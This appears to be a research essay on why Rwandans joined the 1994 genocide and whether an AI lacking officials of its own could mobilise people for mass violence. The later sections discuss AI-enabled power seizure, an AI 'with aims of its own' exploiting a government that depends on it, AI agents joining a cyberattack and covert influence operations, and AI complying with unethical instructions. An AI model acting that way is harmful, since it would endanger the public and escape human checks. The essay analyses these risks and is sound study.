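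It is also hard to believe that missing one more meeting would cut participation in a genocide by 4 per cent. There were about 180 Saturdays in the period, and residents of an average village could still have attended some 160 meetings in dry weather. Perhaps a few meetings were especially important, or perhaps rainy Saturdays were related to something else that affected participation. The rainfall data have the same coarse squares as in the study of armed men. One square is nearly as large as an average commune, so the data show few differences in rainfall between villages in the same commune.

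Bonnier and colleagues found that rain lowered participation only where the officials who ran the meetings came from pro-Hutu parties. In areas under opposition parties, they found suggestive evidence that more rain meant more violence, which may mean that meetings there had made people less willing to kill. They found no similar effect of rain on Sundays, when people went to church, or on public holidays.

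*Umuganda* meetings may have strengthened whatever message local officials wanted to send. These findings count against the idea that the meetings prepared people to kill simply by bringing them together. They also suggest that the meetings did not just train people to join any attack, because such training should have raised participation under both kinds of official. Opposition officials were concentrated in the centre and south, however, so other regional differences could explain part of the contrast.

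### Long exposure to the old kingdom

Any habit of obeying officials may have been much older than *umuganda*. Heldring (2021), in *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, compared villages by how long ago Rwanda's precolonial kingdom had brought them under central rule. Villages that came under its rule a century earlier than others had about twice as much violence during the genocide, but less in the preceding years, when the state was facing rebel attacks.

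Heldring attributes both findings to norms of obedience that parents passed on to their children. In his view, people in these villages were more likely to do what the government wanted, so they killed more when it organized mass killing and less when it pursued peace. His evidence includes an experiment with people on either side of an abandoned boundary of the kingdom. Both groups now live under the same national institutions and share a historical ethnic identity, so neither factor can explain differences in their behavior (Heldring 2016).

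The experiment matters because the link between the old kingdom and violence has another plausible explanation. Heldring's *State Capacity and Violence*, an earlier version of the research, attributed the link to the state's ability to get things done. An official with good records and reliable subordinates could assemble more attackers even if residents were no more obedient than people elsewhere. The later paper *Problematizing state capacity* still cites the 2021 article as evidence of how much the Rwandan state could do. The experiment favours obedience as the explanation, but it took place years after the genocide, and the killing, the trials or the new government may have changed people's attitudes to authority.

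The kingdom may also have expanded first into places that were already different, so Heldring used distance from Nyanza, an early capital, to isolate the effect of early rule. This works only if distance from Nyanza had no other connection to violence in 1994. Rogall notes that villages further from Nyanza still tended to have a smaller share of Tutsi, and therefore fewer potential victims. Nyanza is also in the south, far from the original front, which could explain why nearby villages had less violence while the government was fighting the rebels.

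The earlier version instead used the land's suitability for cattle, because the kingdom had consolidated its power through cattle-based patronage. This has a similar weakness, because Tutsi were traditionally associated with cattle-keeping and attackers stole cattle, among other things.

Events in Butare fit the obedience explanation fairly well. Most of the prefecture stayed calm while the prefect opposed the killing, but the proportion of Hutu who were suspects was later higher there than in the country as a whole. However, the government also sent armed men to Butare, and there were more Tutsi to attack, which could also explain the higher proportion. A general habit of obedience cannot explain the timing by itself, because the prefect and the national extremists had given residents conflicting instructions, and such a habit would not determine which to follow.

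### Settlers on disputed land

People may also have followed officials because they stood to lose land. After independence, the Hutu government moved about 450,000 Hutu to frontier areas and places where many Tutsi lived, partly to defend itself against Tutsi militias abroad. McNamee (2018), in *Mass Resettlement and Political Violence*, argues that the RPF invasion threatened these settlers because the rebels wanted Tutsi refugees to return to land that the government had given away.

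McNamee tested this with a regression discontinuity, which compares places just on either side of a boundary. Localities on the resettled side had more violence during the genocide. A close study of one particularly violent resettled commune also supported the argument that people took part partly because they feared losing land.

The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the boundary. Even if that is right, resettlement could have affected more than people's fear of the RPF. Settlers owed their land to the government, and the bourgmestre controlled who received more. Some might have joined an attack to keep the RPF out, and others because they could not risk offending him. Either motive would have given them a practical reason to follow orders, without any inherited habit of obedience. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to know whether settlers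 attacked where their bourgmestre told them not to.

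## Whether the radio findings and the interview findings contradict each other

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about a tenth of participation to RTLM, but none of the prisoners Straus interviewed gave radio as his main reason for joining. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they mostly answer different questions. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many fewer people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast. Straus asked participants what had moved them, and a man could answer truthfully without knowing what would have happened on his hill without the station.

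The numbers are also closer than the two researchers' conclusions suggest. About 15 per cent of the prisoners Straus interviewed said that radio had led them to take part, which is more than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of a tenth. The two percentages do not measure the same thing, since Straus asked about radio in general and some of those men would probably have joined anyway. But his survey alone is no reason to think that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is too high.

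### One leader and thirty recruits

Suppose that only one man on a hill, a local party leader, listens to RTLM. A broadcast convinces him to attack the Tutsi who live nearby. He goes from house to house and recruits 30 men who have never heard the station, and all 31 join the attack.

Suppose a researcher interviews the leader of an attack and his thirty recruits in prison years later. The recruits say that the leader came to their doors, and the leader says that the radio convinced him. All of them are telling the truth, and only one man in 31, or about 3 per cent, names radio. But if nobody else would have organized an attack, none of the 31 would have taken part without RTLM, so the station's effect is 100 per cent of participation.

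The leader's effect is also 31 people, because the broadcast would have achieved nothing without him. The two effects add up to 200 per cent because when an attack needs both a broadcast and a leader, removing either one prevents it. For the same reason, radio's effect can be larger than the share left over after Rogall's large estimate for armed groups.

Even if a tenth of participation depended on RTLM, that would be compatible with Straus's argument that broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. The same broadcasts might have led hardly anyone to violence in peacetime.

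The result changes if someone else would have acted anyway. The table shows what might have happened on the same hill without the broadcast.

| Without the broadcast | Participants | RTLM's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody organizes an attack | 0 | 31 |
| Another man recruits 20 people | 21 | 10 |
| Another man recruits 30 people, three days later | 31 | 0 |
| An army officer orders the same leader to act the next morning | 31 | 0 |

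The four cases differ only in what would have happened without the station, so the prisoners would give the same answers in all of them. Even the leader's statement that radio convinced him is not reliable evidence of the station's effect, because in the last case he would have attacked without it.

In the third case, RTLM makes the killing start sooner without adding to the number of killers. This resembles the national findings of Nyseth Nzitatira and her colleagues, who linked RTLM coverage to an immediate start but not to higher participation. Even with the same number of killers, a three-day delay could have saved lives, particularly where the RPF was about to arrive.

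In practice, nobody could be sure what would have happened without the broadcast. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that another man would have recruited the same number of people, and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that the army would have given the order. The expected effect of RTLM would then be:

31 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 3.1 people

That is a tenth of participation on the hill, even though a broadcast convinced the man who organized the attack. RTLM could therefore have influenced a great many local leaders even if the national estimate of a tenth is right, as long as most of them were replaceable or would have received orders another way.

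### Leaders who listened

The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued in the 1950s that mass media reach most people indirectly, through local opinion leaders who follow the news and pass it on. Yanagizawa-Drott draws on their work to explain how RTLM could have increased violence in places where people could not receive it.

Several pieces of evidence fit this idea. Prisoners who told Straus that radio had not made them take part said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Those who said it had incited them explained that broadcasts told them what the authorities wanted and reinforced what officials were saying in person. According to Human Rights Watch, the government gave free radios to local authorities in some areas before the genocide. A nun who travelled from Kibuye to Butare at the height of the killing saw new radios at each of the dozens of barriers where men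 stopped her.

However, Rwanda's local leaders had more power than the theory requires. An ordinary opinion leader has to persuade his friends, who can ignore him, but a Rwandan official or militia leader could fine a man who stayed at home or come back with armed men, so if RTLM persuaded the leader, it did not also need to persuade his recruits.

It is less clear that RTLM changed many leaders' minds. Danning cites research on Nazi Germany that found antisemitic radio propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong, but fewer where it had been weak. If RTLM worked the same way, it mainly influenced leaders who were already hostile to Tutsi, and many of them might have organized attacks without it.

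Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates are at least compatible with a small number of listeners having recruited others. He attributes nearly three quarters of RTLM's effect on militia violence to reception in neighbouring villages. Recruiters could also have contributed to what he calls the direct effect. If the invented hill were one of his villages, all thirty recruits would count towards the direct effect, even though none of them had listened.

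RTLM need not have persuaded many leaders. If it was responsible for the participation of about 23,000 of the roughly 230,000 people found guilty of violent crimes, and each leader it persuaded recruited thirty others, there would have been about 740 such leaders, or five per commune. A random sample of 210 perpetrators would contain, on average, fewer than one of these leaders. Straus could have interviewed mostly their recruits and heard very little about RTLM.

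The main difficulty is that Yanagizawa-Drott found a spillover only for militia violence. If leaders who heard RTLM had gone to the next hill and recruited thirty farmers, prosecutions of ordinary civilians should have risen there too. He suggests that information may have spread more easily within militia networks, or that militiamen had more to gain from acting together. Either is possible, but then the spillovers are weak evidence of how the farmers in Straus's survey came to join.

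Danning suggests that militiamen may have crossed into neighbouring villages to hunt people RTLM had named, and perhaps recruited or coerced residents there. If they recruited many civilians, the lack of a spillover for ordinary participants is again hard to explain. Otherwise, much of the spillover may be double counting. The spillovers are therefore fairly weak evidence that RTLM worked through local recruiters.

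### Where they still disagree

Straus calls the effects of radio marginal, while Yanagizawa-Drott considers them important. The disagreement is partly about wording, since a tenth of the perpetrators is a small share but still tens of thousands of people. Neither man's findings support the idea that Rwandans generally did whatever they were told on the radio. Straus compares that idea to the "hypodermic needle" model, in which the media inject opinions directly into the public. He notes that decades of research on political communication have largely discredited this model, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate does not depend on it.

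The findings disagree more seriously about ordinary civilians. Straus thinks radio mainly encouraged hardliners and a few especially violent men. But Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecutions to RTLM, and about 28,000 of those were for what he calls individual violence. Both could be right if the people prosecuted for individual violence joined because someone in their own village had heard the station. Or the estimate for individual violence, the less certain of his two estimates, could be wrong. Asking prisoners whether the man who recruited them had listened to RTLM would test this better than asking only about their own listening.

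The interviews cannot show whether RTLM accounted for a tenth of participation, much less, or somewhat more. On that question, the disagreement between Yanagizawa-Drott's results and the later study by Nyseth Nzitatira and her colleagues matters more than the disagreement between Yanagizawa-Drott and Straus.

### What shutting down RTLM would have changed

Villages without RTLM reception still had officials, soldiers and usually Radio Rwanda. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of neighbouring villages therefore accounts for much of what they did in places RTLM didn't reach. But it cannot show how the interim government would have responded if RTLM had gone off the air everywhere. The government could, for example, have moved RTLM's announcers to Radio Rwanda, where their familiar voices might have overcome listeners' distrust of the state station.

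Kuperman points out that army officers had their own means of communication, which makes the last row of the table likely for the many places where soldiers were involved. The men with the most power to recruit others often had the least need for instructions from RTLM. But some civilian officials may have been hard to reach, since American officials planned in late April to press the government to reopen telephone lines.

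According to Straus, Kuperman also argues that moderate Rwandans did not find the broadcasts convincing. This is a weaker argument, because RTLM did not have to convince moderates if it helped their opponents push them aside. Straus thinks this was its main contribution, because the broadcasts made hardliners seem in control and left other people feeling they had fewer choices.

In 1994, officials and campaigners in Washington argued about whether to jam the station. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* (1997) records that on 3 May the US Committee for Refugees, an advocacy group, urged the government to do so, saying American military personnel had told it they could begin almost immediately. Two days later Frank Wisner, the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, advised the White House against it. The Independent's *America 'in touch with genocide suspect' as UN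 force left Rwanda* quotes his opinion that jamming would be "an ineffective and expensive mechanism that will not accomplish the objective". He cited Rwanda's mountains and the danger to a slow aircraft.

Senator Edward Kennedy renewed the request in his *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994). The Pentagon answered in a memo of 9 June, one of the declassified papers in the Department of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* (1994). The Pentagon rejected ground-based jamming from outside Rwanda as ineffective and identified only one suitable aircraft, Commando Solo. To be fully effective, the aircraft would have had to jam the broadcasts around the clock until the massacres ended.

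Cost was a poor reason to refuse jamming. At $8,500 an hour, continuous flights would have cost about $204,000 a day, or about $12 million for sixty days. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a Pentagon estimate of a total of about $4 million, which would have paid for about twenty days at that rate. Even the higher figure would have been modest if jamming had saved a thousand people. Wisner's doubts about whether jamming would work were more important, although an aircraft above the hills should have avoided some of the problems of a ground transmitter.

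Government lawyers also thought that jamming without UN approval would violate international broadcasting agreements. According to the June memo, action through the UN would probably require a mandate under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorize force. The Council gave France such a mandate two weeks later. An adviser to the French president later claimed that France had been willing to stop RTLM but could not find the transmitter. Human Rights Watch rejected this explanation.

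By July 1995, Pentagon officials were more open to jamming. Hutu extremists were broadcasting from the Burundi-Zaire border, and the officials suggested giving Burundi's government equipment and training to jam them. This would have helped a government silence its opponents, which probably made the legal problem easier than in Rwanda, where the government supported RTLM.

Jamming could have saved some people even if it did not reduce the number of killers. *Rwandan Genocide and the International Law of Radio Jamming* describes a mechanic whose captors let him go after RTLM called for his release. If armed men followed broadcasts that closely, jamming the station might have protected people it named. The US Committee for Refugees also expected jamming to show the genocide's organizers that other countries were serious about stopping them.

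Prudence Bushnell, a State Department official who argued for jamming, had reason to think such signals worked. She told The Nation, in *What the West Gets Wrong About the Rwandan Genocide*, that embassy staff had once put her on the radio because fighting often subsided when important foreigners visited. The next day, a woman thanked her and said nobody had been killed the night before. Bushnell now thinks she was naive. One quiet night is very weak evidence that a foreign broadcast could have stopped the genocide.

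People still disagree about the decision not to jam RTLM. Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of the American documents, considers the broadcasts "essential to the fulfillment of the program of extermination", a stronger claim than either the interviews or the village data support. Kamanzi (2026) reports in *When Jamming Hate Radio RTLM Was Deemed ‘Too Expensive to Save Lives’* that at the 2026 commemoration, President Paul Kagame accused foreign powers of indifference and hesitation.

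The delay may have mattered more than the refusal to jam RTLM. Most of the Tutsi victims were already dead by the time Wisner wrote his memo, so jamming RTLM then could have prevented only a small part of whatever harm it caused. Jamming it during the first ten days of mass killing, when it broadcast 24 hours a day, might have delayed attacks in some communes, but the government would still have had Radio Rwanda unless the aircraft jammed that too.

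## Whether an AI without officials of its own could organise people

No study has tested whether an AI system could mobilize people for group violence. Researchers have studied whether AI can change opinions and persuade people to sign petitions or give to charity, whether people follow orders from machines, and how software helps supervise workers. Applying these results to mass killing requires working out from Rwanda what an organizer needs and then asking whether an AI could provide it, and many of the steps in that argument are inferences.

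The AI considered here has no officials, police or soldiers of its own, but it can send messages, hold conversations and perhaps pay people. RTLM could similarly reach listeners but left most of the recruiting to people on the ground. However, it had the support of a government whose officials and soldiers were already at work.

### What Rwanda's officials supplied

The table lists what local officials and the men around them gave the killing campaign.

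| What the organizers needed | How officials supplied it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of who lived where | Population registers, and cell heads who knew every resident |
| Personal contact | Visits to homes and markets, often by someone the residents knew |
| A claim to lawful authority | Orders from an appointed official, presented as a public duty |
| Assembly | Meetings and communal work that people were used to attending |
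| Supervision | Duty rosters, patrol leaders and neighbours who reported absences |
| Punishment of refusal | Fines and threats, with armed men to back them up |
| Reward | Cattle and other looted property |
| Impunity | A government that dismissed officials who arrested attackers |

Officials had help from soldiers and militiamen, who provided much of the force, and from neighbours, who did much of the watching. An AI could also leave tasks in the table to others, but someone would have to do each of them. The tasks also depended on one another. A fine frightened people only if someone noticed that a man had stayed at home and someone could make him pay.

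The list comes from one country with an unusually dense administration, and organizers elsewhere might manage with less. It is a better guide to why participation was so widespread in Rwanda than to the minimum a group needs to organize violence.

Knowledge of who lived where is probably the easiest item for software to supply, if someone gives it the records. The bourgmestre of Bwakira had to trace a family back to a file from 1948, and computers do that kind of search quickly. But the files belonged to the state, and cell heads knew things that no register contained, such as who had a stranger in the house. This is an inference from how the Rwandan registers worked, because the recent experiments on AI concern the other items in the table.

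### Persuasion by conversation

Most of the recent evidence is about personal contact. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

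The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

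The debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours preparing. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not close the gap between them and the AI.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

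This makes the result harder to apply to a place like rural Rwanda, where many people could not read and a councillor spoke to them at the door. Nobody can say 300 words instantly, so an AI talking aloud might lose much of its advantage, but this is a guess because the experiments used only text.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

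Most of this advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That share is the more useful figure for comparison with recruitment, because a recruiter first has to get someone to take part at all.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to political participation, testing whether conversations with AI systems led British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another, compared with a neutral conversation.

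Together, the two projects are good evidence that AI can get some people to take a small action right after a conversation. But the participants had agreed to take part and were paid to talk. Outside a study, many would have ignored the message. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of people an AI can reach may matter more than how persuasive it is.

### From a petition to weeks of patrols

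Men who joined the killing in Rwanda often had to spend days or weeks patrolling, searching fields and attacking people, at some risk to themselves, whereas signing a petition took a few minutes. The best test of whether AI can get people to make more effort comes from the petition research, where people could click on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for a charity. Those who had talked to the AI about the petition made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out one of the eight petitions. A dull task with little reward is a poor stand-in for communal violence, but the result gives no reason to assume that a large effect on signatures would carry over to harder actions.

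The conversations increased petition signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not. An AI might therefore be quite good at getting people with violent views to act on them, as Straus thinks RTLM did with hardliners, but much less useful for recruiting the ordinary farmers who made up most of the perpetrators. However, many Rwandans feared an RPF victory without wanting to kill anyone, and it is hard to say whether they are more like the people who supported the petition's cause or those who did not.

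Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. They had only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a 13-point shift in opinion as a measure of how many people would act.

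What the AI asked people to do also matters. Most people already approve of helping children, so a persuader can appeal to that value. Someone who asks a man to kill his neighbour needs him to violate values he probably holds and to turn against the neighbour's whole family. Many Rwandan recruits knew their victims, and some tried to save the ones they knew best.

An AI's influence may fade over months but could still be strong enough for a first attack, since Rwandan organizers often needed people to act within hours or days. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months.

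Luft found that men who recoiled from their first killing became used to it later. If the same is true elsewhere, an AI might not have to persuade someone afresh each day. But in the accounts Luft collected, other people were usually present to push a man into the first attack and bring him back for the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or strengthen its effects. That would be more relevant to the patrols than anything measured so far.

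A bigger difference is that people in the experiments acted separately. Among the prisoners Straus interviewed, the average attack involved more than a hundred people, and a farmer's willingness to join probably depended on whether he expected others to come. At a meeting he could see them. An AI could tell each man privately that his neighbours had agreed, but he would have to trust it until they turned up. This is an inference from how Rwandan officials assembled people. A public message might solve part of the problem, but it would also warn the victims and the police.

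### Orders from a machine

Persuasion may matter less if people simply do what a machine tells them. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, many participants obeyed an authority figure who told them to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* describes a milder version with a robot in charge. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 20 participants took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 pressed all ten buttons on the shock generator.

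With so few people, the true rate of obedience to the robot could be from about 68 to 99 per cent. Almost everyone in both groups obeyed, so a harsher procedure might have revealed a difference between them. More importantly, participants in a university study could reasonably assume that the scientists had approved what the robot said. The study is therefore better evidence that people will accept a machine as speaking for an institution than that they will obey one that has no institution's support.

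Research on workplaces suggests that machines have less authority than people. In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that employees were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found a similar difference when the supervisor advised people to behave morally, because employees worried less about what an AI would think of them. They were more willing to follow its advice when it seemed more human. Worry about others' opinions is particularly relevant to Rwanda, where a man might spare a child when he was alone but not when his group was watching. Few people would fear an AI's bad opinion in the same way, but they might well fear that it would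 report them to someone who could punish them.

An AI would also have difficulty establishing legitimacy. Bourgmestres could present the killing as a public duty because they were the people who normally announced public duties. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain tend to judge political outreach by AI negatively and regard AI as an inappropriate speaker. They may still be convinced, since other research has found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Doubts about the speaker probably weaken an AI's commands more than its arguments, because an order depends on who gives it, while a good argument can work whoever makes it.

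*On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context* cites earlier experiments in which people felt less responsible for an action when they were obeying someone. Researchers can measure this by asking people directly or by having them estimate the time between an action and its result, which people usually judge to be shorter when they have chosen the action freely. It is unclear whether an order from an AI would reduce people's sense of responsibility in the same way. It may be a less comforting excuse than an order from a bourgmestre, especially in front of neighbours.

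### Work that software supervises

Supervision is easier to automate than authority. *Umuganda* and the patrols relied on lists of who was supposed to attend and on people who checked attendance. Companies already use software for much of this kind of checking.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, found that software tracked the work but did not replace managers, who looked into the circumstances behind the data and decided when to intervene. The study calls this "conditional algorithmic management" because managers' decisions and the software's operation were so closely mixed. Workers also turned to online communities to understand how the system evaluated them.

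The workers had reason to care about the software's records because the company using it paid their wages and could discipline or dismiss them. An AI with no company, police force or group of neighbours to back it could record that a man had not turned up, but he would lose nothing by ignoring the record. In Rwanda, a man who did not turn up risked a fine or worse. A warehouse worker can also resign, whereas a Rwandan farmer could not easily leave his hill during the genocide. The comparison therefore suggests that software could make an existing hierarchy more efficient, but it is weak evidence that software could replace one.

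### Paying people online

An AI with money could offer rewards instead of threatening punishment. AI agents, which can use websites and other tools without a person directing each step, can already hire people through at least one online marketplace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent could become involved in physical crimes this way, although it has no body.

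Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks on the marketplace RentAHuman about two weeks after it opened. Customers had posted about a third of the tasks through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so this does not prove that an AI had decided to post any of them. Tasks posted through the ordinary web page may also have come from software, which can operate such pages. Some of the tasks involved fraud or impersonation, and workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or a machine.

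The tasks attracted about 51,000 applications, so there was no shortage of people willing to work for an unknown employer, but very few seem to have got any work. Mehta and Deshkumar write that customers had at least partly filled 97.4 per cent of the tasks. This cannot be right, because their own table lists more than half as still open. The 295 they count as filled are apparently individual places, out of 12,049 offered. If so, only about 2.4 per cent of the places were filled.

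These were mostly small jobs with a median price of $25, and a worker who disliked one could ignore it. People might also contribute to something harmful without knowing its purpose, which is a real danger but very different from the mobilization in Rwanda, where the killers could see what they were doing and organizers needed them to keep doing it. Money is also a poor substitute for impunity. The more serious the crime, the more a sensible person would want to know who was paying and whether the police would come.

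AI systems can do some organizing among themselves. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the technology company Hugging Face. Hackenburg and colleagues write that people have also reportedly used AI in covert influence operations, where it converses with members of the public who do not know who is behind it. But software agents do not fear prison or care what their neighbours think, so coordination among them is weak evidence about whether people would follow an AI.

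### Contact at scale

The strongest reason to think an AI could do without officials is that it could talk to many people at once. A councillor can have only one private conversation at a time, while an AI could talk to everyone willing to listen, answer their particular objections and return the next day. It might also need to persuade only a few people who could then recruit others, which is one way RTLM may have had its effect.

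Rwanda gives this argument some support. Ntaganzwa, before he became bourgmestre, and the butcher in Shyanda both organized people without holding office, so a post was not strictly necessary to start.

But lack of time to talk was probably not what held Rwandan organizers back. The country had about 1.26 million Hutu men of working age and 6,300 cells:

1,260,000 men ÷ 6,300 cells = 200 men per cell

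200 men × 14 minutes ≈ 47 hours

In about five ten-hour days, a cell head could have spoken to each man for as long as the conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted, though a meeting was much quicker. The Rwandan state could already reach people, yet recruiters still relied on groups, threats and armed men. This suggests that conversations alone would not have been enough, although an AI might have been more convincing than a cell head.

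In countries with a less dense administration than Rwanda's, an AI's ability to contact large numbers of people would be a greater advantage, but it would have less to build on because people would have no habit of turning out when an official called. Ntaganzwa and the butcher are also weaker precedents for an AI without officials than they seem. Ntaganzwa had a political party behind him, and the butcher gathered a crowd only after commune officials had changed sides.

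The case for contact at scale therefore depends on whether an AI could turn many people into a group that does something dangerous and keeps doing it when some members want to stop. Nobody has tested this. The experiments show only that an AI can persuade many separate people to do something easy.

### Force and protection from punishment

Sceptics can point out that even Rwandan officials, who had everything else listed in the table, usually needed armed men. Rogall estimates that each additional armed man or leader brought in about seven civilian perpetrators. This also suggests that someone had to be there in person, though his data cannot show whether armed men and leaders forced civilians to take part or led them by example.

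If a bourgmestre could not organize a massacre without armed support, an AI with no office and no armed support would be in an even weaker position. This inference from Rwanda is fairly strong because it does not depend on how persuasive the AI is. A man who has changed his mind can leave a conversation more easily than he could get away from a group of attackers at his door.

Protection from punishment is more complicated, because the killers in April 1994 acted on an expectation of safety, and many turned out to be wrong. An AI could in principle create the same false expectation with promises alone. But Rwandans could see soldiers joining the attacks, which was better evidence than a promise. An AI acting against the government could not arrange for people to see anything similar, and the first arrests would show that its promises were worthless.

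Attackers also fare worse when the local authorities oppose them, as happened in Taba until Akayesu changed his position. People recruited by an AI would presumably have faced at least as much resistance, and they would have had no army or sympathetic government to send reinforcements.

This argument applies best to killing by large numbers of ordinary people in a country with a working government. A small group that already had weapons and wanted to use them would not need anyone to assemble a crowd or punish those who refused. An AI that encouraged or helped such a group could contribute to serious violence without doing most of what Rwandan officials did. The argument is also weaker where the police have collapsed or sympathize with the attackers, because an AI would then have less to overcome, though somebody else would be letting the attackers go unpunished and probably supplying the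 force as well.

### Working through people who already hold power

An AI would not have to build a hierarchy if it could use an existing one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. If AI systems could do enough of the work of those soldiers and officials, the plotters would need fewer people.

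Rwanda's leaders needed farmers to take part in the killing because they had too few armed men, but a government with enough obedient machines might not need civilians. The argument about coups is therefore better evidence that AI could reduce the number of people needed for mass violence than that an AI could organize large numbers of them.

An AI that served officials, or influenced them while they kept their posts, would be a closer parallel with Rwanda. Through them it would gain what it lacked on its own, including access to registers, a way to call meetings, police who could punish refusal, and a claim to lawful authority. A telephone call set off the killing in Mukingo, which suggests that distance is no obstacle when the caller has influence and the person who answers can organise people locally.

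Reluctance to obey machines would matter less in this case. Lanz and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI than from a human, but residents would hear the order from an official they knew and might never learn that an AI had suggested it. Only the official would have to accept the suggestion, and he might welcome it if it served his ambitions.

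Officials might also ask AI for things they would hesitate to ask of a person. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people had an incentive to cheat on tasks and could delegate them to a machine. When people had to write explicit rules for the machine, about 75 per cent behaved honestly, fewer than when they did the task themselves. Dishonesty increased further when they could give the machine a general goal without saying how to reach it.

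This resembles the Rwandan officials' letters about "the enemy". Vague instructions to a person or a machine let the writer avoid stating what he wanted. The resemblance is limited, since cheating in an experiment is trivial compared with ordering a murder, and the officials had human subordinates who understood them perfectly well.

The same research found that AI systems were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions, although safeguards could reduce their compliance. If the finding also applies to more serious wrongdoing, a government that gave its administrative work to AI would not face the kind of refusal by officials that delayed the killing in several parts of Rwanda.

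Leaders who replaced officials with AI would also take a risk, because fewer people could then check what the systems were doing or stop them. An AI with aims of its own might find it easier to use a government that depended on it than to recruit a population that had no reason to obey it.

Acting through existing authorities would require the least of the AI itself, and it best fits what happened in Rwanda, where successful organizers nearly always had a connection to people in power. That this would work is still an inference, because the experiments on delegation involved small acts of cheating, and none tested whether officials would let an AI guide them into organizing violence.

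Much also depends on whether AI systems would refuse to take part. A government could probably replace an AI that refused more easily than a prefect like Butare's, if it could get another AI that would comply.
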